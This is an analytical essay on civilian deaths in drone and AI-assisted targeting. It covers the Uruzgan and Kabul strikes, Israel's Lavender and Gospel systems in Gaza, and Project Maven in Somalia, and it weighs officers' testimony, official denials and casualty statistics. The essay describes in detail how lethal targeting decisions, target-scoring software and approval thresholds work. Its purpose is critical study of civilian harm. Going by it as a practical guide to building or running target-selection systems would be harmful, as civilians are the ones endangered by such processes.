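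At 6:17 the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, which the crew took as a sign that the travellers were Taliban. A survivor later said that both men and women had got out to pray, but at 7:38 the pilot passed on a count of 21 "military-age males" and no women.

By then the convoy had turned away from Khod, after two fighter jets flew over. One of the screeners wrote that the convoy was now too far from the troops to be flanking them. The pilot never passed this on. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the village when the gunship's crew first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters hit them.

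Shortly after 8 a.m. a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, walked into the special forces operations centre at Kandahar and looked at the same video. He saw no hostile act or intent and advised against an airstrike. The officers there agreed to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander did not know about this plan. He had come to believe that the Taliban were surrounding him, and at around 9 a.m. he ordered two Kiowa helicopters to attack.

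The helicopters stopped firing when one of their crews noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women and children. The Predator crew in Nevada were still joking about how to treat a chest wound. Some minutes later they saw the women and children too, and told each other there had been "no way to tell from here".

The number of dead is still uncertain. The Americans counted 15 or 16 men, while village elders said 23 people had died, including boys of three and four. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that the Army later paid compensation for 23 deaths, so 23 is the better supported figure.

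Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also blamed the command posts, which had failed to analyse the situation for the ground commander. McHale praised that commander for waiting several hours but concluded that the extra time "was wasted". General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

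One of McHale's investigators found 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm the target, and 13 where they altered what the screeners had told them. The crew's squadron commander replied that the air controller with the ground troops had been leaning towards a strike from the start. Gregory thinks both had a point, and the 5:14 message supports the squadron commander.

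The crew had watched these people pray, mend a tyre and push their vehicles uphill. As the convoy forded a river, the pilot said he hoped the water would drown them. This shows little sign of recognition. The crew did discuss whether children affected the rules for a strike, but the pilot was "not worried from our standpoint so much", since that decision belonged to the ground commander, who had to weigh the lives but could not see the people. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, uses the Uruzgan strike to challenge the claim that the law of war protects civilians well enough.

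### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and well over 100 civilians at the airport. Over the next three days, American forces received more than 60 intelligence reports of further attacks, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August they flew up to six Reapers over a compound they linked to the group. The following timeline comes from a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

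| Time | What the car and its passengers did | What the strike team made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | A white Corolla stopped at the compound and collected a bag | A lead worth following |
| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound | At about this time, a report arrived that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the boot | Explosives |
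| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approached it | An attack that could be minutes away, and an accomplice |

At 4:53 p.m., eight hours and one minute after the first sighting, a Hellfire missile hit the car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, which had an office in the compound where the men unloaded the jugs. The items he had loaded included containers of water, according to The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare*. Azmat Khan, a reporter who reconstructed the day from the drone video, said in Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022) that the video shows Ahmadi "doing his job".

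Ten people died. CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists their names and ages. Seven were children, and the youngest was two years old. The strike team had reported only two adult men in the courtyard. When they reviewed the video, they found a few partly hidden figures moving there.

The fireball was much bigger than a Hellfire missile should cause, which seemed to prove them right, and they reported that explosives in the car had gone off. Investigators later decided that a propane tank was the most likely cause. Central Command knew of possible civilian deaths on the day of the strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. But on 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, still called the strike "righteous", and McKenzie did not publicly admit the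 mistake until 17 September.

Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and the heightened threat, and found no criminal negligence. He didn't question the original intelligence. In remarks quoted by Janes, he said the mistake was probably in linking that intelligence to "a specific house" and to that car. McKenzie still believed it was the right house, because militants fired rockets from it the next day.

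McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that the team had not had "the luxury of time" to build a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car but shows only one day of its driver's life. Ahmadi's errands looked like preparations partly because nobody had watched him run them on an ordinary day. Video from the week before could have cleared him, if anyone had recorded it.

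### How more video can strengthen a mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence as fitting it. It differs from automation bias in that the belief can come from anyone, including the person who holds it. In Uruzgan the belief came from flashing headlights and intercepted radio traffic, and in Kabul from a house and a type of car.

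Long watching can make this worse because it gives a crew time to misread many things, while an officer who looked for 20 seconds would have had time to misread only one. Suppose a crew thinks there is one chance in ten that a driver is an attacker, which is odds of 1 to 9. They see him load some jugs. Innocent drivers load jugs about as often as attackers do, so this shouldn't change the odds. If the crew instead assumes attackers are twice as likely to do so, the odds double. After five such mistakes, the odds reach 32 to 9, a 78% chance, though the crew has learned nothing about whether he is an attacker.

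The Predator crew also had explanations for not seeing rifles. The pilot said that Afghan men had taken to wrapping weapons in their clothes, and the sensor operator recalled an earlier strike in which a crew had seen no weapons for hours, but photographs of the dead showed plenty. It was reasonable to remember that strike, but if seeing a weapon and not seeing one both point to a fighter, looking longer for weapons cannot clear anyone.

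The cameras' narrow view made these readings possible. Gregory (2011) reports in *From a View to a Kill* that observers compared zooming in with a Predator's camera to looking through a soda straw. The screeners' unit doubled its staff during the Uruzgan operation, but the additional people had the same narrow view. In Kabul, the cameras had followed the car all day, so they had shown very little of the courtyard where children would come out to meet it.

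Observers misread the local culture and took ordinary behaviour as evidence of hostility. They counted stopping to pray at dawn as a sign, though any devout Muslim might have done so. The air controller at Khod believed that people with vehicles in such a poor area either belonged to the Taliban or had their support. The Intercept (2021) reported that picking up a laptop bag and driving a Corolla, a common car in Kabul, counted against Ahmadi. McHale recommended that the military stop using the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013.

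Ignorance of Afghanistan can't be the whole explanation, because the Afghan soldiers at Khod also thought the vehicles were bringing Taliban reinforcements. In their experience, nobody came down from there at night with lights on.

In Uruzgan, the people who read the video best were those with less stake in finding a threat. The screeners reported children within minutes of the gunship's departure. The lead screener worked for a contractor and said that she had to be completely sure of anything she reported, in case the Air Force complained to her employer. Cowan saw no hostile intent after only a short look. He is an imperfect witness, because he told McHale's team this after everyone knew who had died, and he also testified that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout. Still, his case suggests that a brief check can correct a long one if the person checking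 has the standing to object and looks at the original evidence, which an officer who sees only a machine's score cannot do.

### Gregory's argument about closeness

In his 2011 article, Gregory rejects the idea that drone crews kill easily because war looks like a video game to them. Crews in Nevada told visitors that they were only 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen. Gregory accepts that they felt close to the battlefield, but asks which people there they felt close to. A commander at Creech described hearing gunfire and a soldier's voice on the radio calling for help. A Predator pilot wrote "I knew people down there", meaning the American soldiers and marines whose faces and figures he had learned to recognise through his cameras.

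A drone crew's closeness to the soldiers on the ground could make killing easier. Gregory cites Grossman's claim that people overcome their resistance to killing partly because they feel answerable to their comrades. If so, a crew that feels responsible for those soldiers will see threats to them everywhere, while the Afghans on the screen remain strangers. Gregory concludes that the Predator crew's identification with the special forces had "converted civilians into combatants".

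The pilot's testimony supports this view. When asked why he had kept open the possibility that the convoy was attacking, he called it "the most conservative call". One of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, had understood "conservative" to mean holding fire, but the pilot meant "keeping our guys on the ground safe". A separate Air Force investigation found that wanting to support the troops gave him a "strong desire to find weapons", which coloured his reports.

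Gregory's argument is weakest in the role it gives to video. The Predator's camera was on the convoy, miles from the soldiers, and the crew knew those soldiers through a radio link that sometimes broke up. Any loyalty the crew felt toward them came from hearing a voice and from a sense of duty. Such loyalty doesn't depend on video, and an officer who reviews a machine-made list after an attack on his own country could feel it just as strongly.

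Crews who watch a man at home, with no troops nearby, may also react differently. The Intercept's account of the interviews for Phelps's book includes an intelligence analyst on a CIA team who watched a man for six months, saw him walk his children to school and found it hard when the time came to kill him. Another operator told Phelps it was "ridiculous" to think crews didn't see a target's humanity after eight hours. The team in Kabul also watched for eight hours, but they were looking for a bomb.

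### The strikes that nobody investigates

Defenders of drone crews can reply that these cases are unrepresentative, because investigations follow civilian deaths. If a crew watches a farmer for six hours, decides he is only a farmer and does not strike, there is usually no inquiry. Hardly anyone outside the military would have heard of the Uruzgan convoy if the officers at Kandahar had reached the ground commander with their plan to stop and search the vehicles.

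In an earlier case, at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan in September 2009, a German commander ordered two American F-15 jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. According to Gregory's essay, the pilots saw crowds of people on their screens, were reluctant to strike, and proposed scattering the crowd first. The commander overruled them, and the bombs killed between 60 and more than 140 civilians. People know about the pilots' reluctance only because it failed to prevent the strike. The pilots were flying fast jets and had not followed anyone for hours.

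Two disasters show that hours of watching do not guarantee that a crew will identify people correctly or care about them, but they cannot show how often crews fail. To find that out, researchers would need records of strikes that crews called off, or a random sample of surveillance flights, with someone on the ground to establish who the people were.

Larry Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. This comparison is the nearest thing to a rate. Drones may have had harder missions, so it doesn't prove that watching increases the risk to civilians, but it makes it hard to claim that a persistent camera protected them by itself.

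Records of failures are also incomplete. The Pentagon released the Uruzgan file in 2011 only after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court. It withheld at least 400 pages and the video, and the file has no testimony from either sensor operator. The US military has since severely restricted what it releases about drone strikes.

### Fast strikes without a machine-made list

The US Air Force wanted to kill faster well before software could propose people as targets. Gregory writes that by 2011 it normally took 30 to 45 minutes to attack a new target after finding it, and the Air Force hoped to cut this to less than two minutes.

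The American unit Talon Anvil shows how speed and loose rules could endanger civilians in the war against Islamic State. It operated from 2014 to 2019 and had about 20 members, according to The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq*. They worked in three shifts around the clock and reviewed drone footage and tips from Kurdish and Syrian allies. The most senior enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant, could order a strike, according to The Week's *NYT*, which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Former staff told the newspaper that the unit regularly got round the procedures meant to protect civilians.

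A former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on hundreds of the unit's missions called its members "ruthlessly efficient" but said they "made a lot of bad strikes". Lewis told the newspaper that the campaign in Syria caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. The Times of Israel's *Covert US army unit tasked with fighting IS repeatedly killed civilians* reports that other current and former officials described the deaths as collateral damage. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and Lewis's figure covers more than one unit.

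Talon Anvil had drones and live video, and people rather than software chose its targets, but it had little reason to keep watching. When a sergeant can approve a strike himself, he doesn't have to spend another hour persuading a general or a lawyer, so the crew has less time to notice a child.

Rules can also reduce civilian casualties. In the year after McChrystal tightened the limits on airstrikes in July 2009, the number of civilian casualties caused by American and allied forces fell by 28%, even though that year included the Kunduz and Uruzgan strikes.

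A kill quota can do as much harm as a missing rule. The Intercept describes a 2019 drone campaign in Helmand province, Afghanistan, in which commanders measured success by the number of people killed and authorised strikes on unarmed men they suspected of carrying walkie-talkies or wearing tactical vests. A crew can spot a vest in a few seconds, and under those orders it had little need to keep watching the man.

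## Officers' testimony on machine-made target lists in Gaza

Soldiers in Talon Anvil picked the targets themselves, but in Gaza, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, software proposed thousands of people to kill, and officers approved them after a check that took seconds. Abraham interviewed the six for the investigation that made Lavender public, which +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published in April 2024. All six had served in the war that followed 7 October 2023, when armed groups led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. They spoke anonymously, and Abraham refers to some of them by a letter.

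### How Lavender scored people

The officers said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Lavender's developers had trained it on data about known members. The program learned which features those members shared, then searched for those features among Gaza's 2.3 million people.

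In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name on how to build such a "target machine". He suggested features that might raise a person's rating, such as changing phones every few months, and expected the software to find more by itself. He complained that human staff were a "bottleneck" because no number of them could produce enough targets per day in a war.

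Someone has to decide how high a rating must be before a person becomes a target. The investigation's best-known figure, 37,000 people marked as suspected militants, was the highest the count reached. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the program also marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom he didn't consider militants. If he was right, Lavender had learned to treat some civilians' habits as signs that a person was a militant.

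The error rate of about 10% comes from a manual check roughly two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. If the sample was 300 people, the true error rate could easily have been between 7% and 13%. More importantly, the result holds only for the threshold and definition in use that week. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, and more of those would presumably have been mistakes. The staff also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many people who never fought.

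Lavender could also identify a man correctly while the army bombed someone else. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man.

### Approving a target before October 2023 and after

In Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army was prepared to kill at home with his family around him. The approval process, which officers called "incrimination", was slow, but the list had only a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. Abraham's sources describe a much shorter procedure for the junior men.

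| Step | Earlier wars | Junior targets early in this war |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that he is a fighter | An officer cross-checked the evidence | An officer accepted the rating and checked that the target was male |
| Counting the people in the house | Intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying who was there | Software estimated the number from pre-war lists of residents |
| Confirming that he is at home | An officer had to know this in real time | A tracking program sent an alert, sometimes hours before the strike |
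| Looking at the result | Staff listened to phone calls between bereaved relatives | The air force reported whether the bomb had destroyed the building |

To estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, the software took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten pre-war residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the house probably held ten people or nobody, or more than ten if others had taken shelter there. One source said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

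The estimate mattered because the army allowed up to a set number of civilian deaths for each junior target. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week. It then dropped to five for a time, which he said made it "really difficult for us to attack". Even under the limit of five, the strike on the house with ten people in it would have been approved.

An alert from "Where's Daddy?" could be out of date by the time of the strike. One source recalled a man who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., and nobody had checked again in the seven hours between. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. In Kabul, the strike team followed Zemari Ahmadi's car for about eight hours.

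No one checked the results of strikes afterwards, at least for junior targets, so the sources didn't know how many civilians they had killed in each strike or whether the target himself was dead. Staff used to monitor phone calls after strikes. The calls must have been terrible to listen to, and they gave intelligence officers something like what drone crews see when relatives carry a body away. Staff could also discover mistakes from them. Without the calls, the army could go on assuming that Lavender was right nine times out of ten.

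### Where the 20 seconds come from

The claim that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target seems to rest on B. alone. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human". Other sources supported the narrower claim that, for junior targets, the army required only a check that the target was male. Later in April 2024, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and many retellings do the same.

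The 20 seconds B. described covered only one stage of the process. The army then assessed civilian harm and chose a weapon, so it spent longer than that on a strike. But by the officers' account, nobody in those later stages checked again whether the man was a fighter.

The check made some sense as a way to catch errors. Neither group has women in its military wing, so if a target was a woman, the software had probably made a mistake. The check would reveal that a man had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son.

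Officers apparently did the check by ear, since B. remarked that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He may have heard many of these men speak. Hearing a man talk to his daughter for a few seconds could make him seem as real as video could, but someone listening only for the pitch of a voice might not take in the words.

### Twenty seconds, half an hour or eight hours

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Watching each of them by drone for eight hours would take 296,000 hours, or 1,440 times as long. A hundred drones flying day and night would take four months. A 10% error rate would mean Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000.

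The eight hours are an assumption, roughly the length of the observation in Kabul. The army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths. The figure also leaves out the families who were at home with a target.

An army could have read about all these people, though none could have watched them all. Spending half an hour on each person's file would have taken 18,500 hours, which 100 officers could have worked through in 23 shifts each. B.'s workload suggests that he also had some time to spare. If he checked 60 people a day, he spent 20 minutes in total. Five minutes per person would have taken five hours, which is a lot for someone with other duties but hardly impossible.

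Another source defended the short checks by saying a junior militant wasn't worth the staff time. He was willing to accept mistaken attacks and civilian deaths as a result. Army planners evidently made a similar judgement about bombs. Three sources said the army used only unguided ones on junior targets because guided ones were expensive.

It is unclear how many people the army killed this way, though B. spoke of "thousands of people". The sources also disagree about when it happened. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. But the army reportedly didn't approve Lavender's lists wholesale until about two weeks into the war, and another source said the army was tracking everyone on the lists a few weeks after that. If E. is right, officers may have used the 20-second check for a much shorter period than most accounts imply.

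### The military's denial and the Washington Post

The Guardian published the full reply from the Israeli military (IDF) as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In it, the IDF calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and says others misunderstand its directives and the law. It says that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It says its procedures require an independent examination by an analyst and a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every target. It also says that the clear majority of its munitions are guided, and it rejects the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

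The denial about prediction is hard to believe, because an Israeli officer had already described such a system. In footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre explained how a program ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said the unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and insisted that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

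In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott thinks that the military's account of its rules and the officers' account of what they did could both be true, and notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Elliott also reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that software is only a preliminary step. They say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then study its proposals in a "target room" and, according to Mimran, sometimes send them back. Their account may well describe senior targets, or later months, better than it describes junior men in October 2023.

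Elliott doubts that the reviews were careful in the first days. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Those figures would give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as B. spent, so they are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. Cox, a former military lawyer, objects in a reply beneath the article that many attacks don't need a lawyer's review. He also warns against relying on unnamed sources, who may not know much about the whole process.

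Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), a Washington Post investigation published that December, deals at length with the Gospel, the program for buildings and other sites. According to the text in the NZ Herald, the Gospel quickly produced hundreds more targets when the army had used up much of its stock, and two people familiar with the operation said this let the campaign continue without a break. The Jerusalem Post's summary gives an example of what such software can miss. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and an internal audit found that the system couldn't tell when they meant the fruit. The summary also quotes Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who argues that finding enemy forces faster makes a war shorter and less deadly.

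In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) study automation bias among American cadets. They write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite only Dwoskin's article for this and give no evidence of their own about how long reviews took.

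Kahn and colleagues' explanation is also compatible with B.'s account. He said that commanders accepted that Lavender was right 90% of the time, and that officers then stopped checking anything except the target's sex. Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders made this choice, but that doesn't show the checks were any longer.

Both sides accept that Israel used software to gather information on people and propose places to attack, that a human formally approved each strike, and that the army struck thousands of targets within days. They disagree about how long officers looked at each file, whether they could rely on a rating alone, and whether Lavender's output amounted to a list of people to kill. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file could settle the first question, if they exist. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces’ Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British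 defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. On the available evidence, it judges that the army used the systems more for speed than for accuracy.

### What the reviewers said they felt

B. and everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier," he told Abraham. He said he trusted statistics more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

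This is partly Ronald Arkin's argument for detached robots, since the software kept B.'s grief out of the choice of names. It also describes a moral buffer well. But anger still affected the targeting, because people decided how low a target's rating could be and how many civilians could die. D., another officer, thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge".

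None of the officers Abraham quotes describes a junior target as an individual, whereas the drone crews who spoke to Lee described how a target spent his days and what his children were like. One of Abraham's sources called the junior targets "garbage targets". C. said that if a strike fell through, "you don't care", because another 36,000 people were waiting.

The officers did show concern when the numbers were large or when they learned what a strike had done. B. said that killing over 100 civilians to reach one battalion commander "crosses some red line". The source who described the 3 a.m. bombing said it had affected him and made him want to be interviewed. A third source had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. This made sense to him then, but he later called it "a serious decision".

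Campo's drone crews also reported more distress about bystanders than about targets, but they usually saw the bystanders, while a reviewer in Gaza might never hear of them. The officers who agreed to talk to a critical journalist may have had more regrets than most, so indifference could have been more common than these interviews suggest.

Newer interviews complicate the idea that reviewers failed to recognise people because they knew too little about them. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer said he had known of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its evening, with a man talking to his wife, or the sound of a television, prayer or a crying baby. He then cleared the strikes. When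 asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

He had much the same kind of knowledge that Coeckelbergh expected to produce empathy in drone crews, but it didn't stop him. If his account is accurate, he saw these people as human beings with lives but gave those lives little or no weight. A longer check would have made no difference, because he already knew the family was there.

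Abraham and Szor say that some of the soldiers spoke out of guilt or shame, and others out of pride in their professional accomplishments. The film leaves out their feelings to keep attention on the victims, which limits its value as evidence of moral injury. Abraham had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in his earlier reports, so the film isn't fully independent evidence for the Lavender story, and the 24 may include some of the original six.

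Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. Other critics question what the witnesses could have known. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and argues that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as deliberate mass killing. In *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) says that intelligence and casualty estimates informed decisions that others made.

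That is a fair warning about what the film can show about overall policy. An intelligence officer may not know why a commander ordered a strike, or how often commanders turned one down. But the officer who heard the families says he gave the clearance himself, and his account of what he heard doesn't depend on having seen the whole system.

### Who set the pace

About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the Israeli cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi said the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets." *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. If the account is accurate, Netanyahu was demanding faster strikes than the army's approval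 process allowed.

Noah Sylvia, a RUSI analyst, told Arab News in *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that the air force had already run out of targets in the wars of 2014 and 2021, and so built a database of tens of thousands for the next war. Many of these must have been candidates that nobody had yet approved, because otherwise Halevi could have given Netanyahu a different answer.

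The strike counts also suggest that Lavender did not start the rush. The army struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. It said it had attacked 15,000 by 10 November, 35 days into the war, so its rate after the first 100 hours was about 15 an hour. The bombing was therefore fastest before officers could adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. This comparison is rough, because most of the early targets were probably buildings the army already knew about, and a single building may take several bombs.

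Software mattered more once the prepared targets ran short. B. said that officers were "constantly being pressured" to produce more targets and that superiors shouted at them. Lowering the threshold let them comply within a day, faster than any team of analysts could have by cross-checking evidence. The Gospel similarly kept the air force from having to slow down. Ben Daniel believes that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to do what they intended, and the officers' accounts of the pressure on them mostly support this.

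Several experts who spoke to +972 Magazine also blame people rather than programs. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that how an army uses these systems depends on "human decisions". The technology writer Brian Merchant said that AI gives a military a rationale for being more violent or careless than it could otherwise justify. If he is right, the software would also have shaped the policy. Ben Daniel similarly writes that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions.

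E. said the army stopped its mass strikes on junior men mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources mentioned American pressure, and said most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed, so the programs could no longer link a man to an address. It's hard to say whether the army would have made every junior member a target without software to find them. B. said that before the war Israel didn't routinely track these men and didn't know who they were.

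## The American Maven system in Somalia, Syria and Iran

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from officers who used it. Comparable testimony about Maven is scarce, although American forces have used it in combat since 2017. The public evidence on Maven is mainly accuracy figures, a staffing comparison from exercises, counts of deaths in Somalia, and reports on a few strikes that killed civilians.

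### From labelling video to ranking targets

Maven was first used to label objects in drone video, and some of its first users thought it was useless. Lawfare's review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) describes special operators who disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. Such a tool can be useful as long as somebody checks each detection, because a false alarm then takes only a few seconds to dismiss.

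Later figures for Maven were better. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, made public in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Correctly identifying a truck also does not establish whether its driver is a fighter.

Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir's platform, Maven Smart System, had access to 179 data sources by 2024, according to CSIS. Late that year Palantir added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

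Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could then ask the system for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Software that once helped analysts get through their video now makes lists of targets, though most of the categories Klare names are objects rather than people.

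### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of what Maven saves comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, narrowing them down to the lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

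Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many people regard as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps had about 20.

The comparison measures efficiency, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, also judged its progress that way. The comparison is much weaker evidence about mistakes, because the 2003 cell worked in a real war, where the enemy hid among civilians and the records were sometimes wrong. The organisers of an exercise already know what each practice target is, and no civilians live there.

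The claim has also become stronger as others have repeated it. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former head of the agency that runs part of Maven, said that the 20 people had outperformed the 2003 cell. He also said that Maven could already handle 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Probasco had described as a hope of army leaders. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, gave a more modest figure for a different task. According to Hvylya's summary of The Economist, he said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower.

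If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The 1,000 decisions would include those to dismiss a target, which the army also counts. Nobody has shown that a cell of this size works at that rate in war.

Maven could also give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, who ran the project in its early years, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, an analyst on an eight-hour shift spent less than 15 minutes on analysis. If the software gathers the data, the analyst could spend several hours on the same target, or a commander could ask for many more targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can check the software's labels, but this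 holds only if they have time to check them and do so.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's algorithms were first trained on thousands of hours of drone video of Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November, reports that American forces began using them at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

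Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
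| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

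The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153. These numbers are small enough that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four, even if the risk per strike had not changed.

Maven was also only one of several changes. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Until then, American forces had needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

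Strikes had also begun to rise by then. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The number more than doubled in 2017, although Maven was in the country only for the last few weeks of that year.

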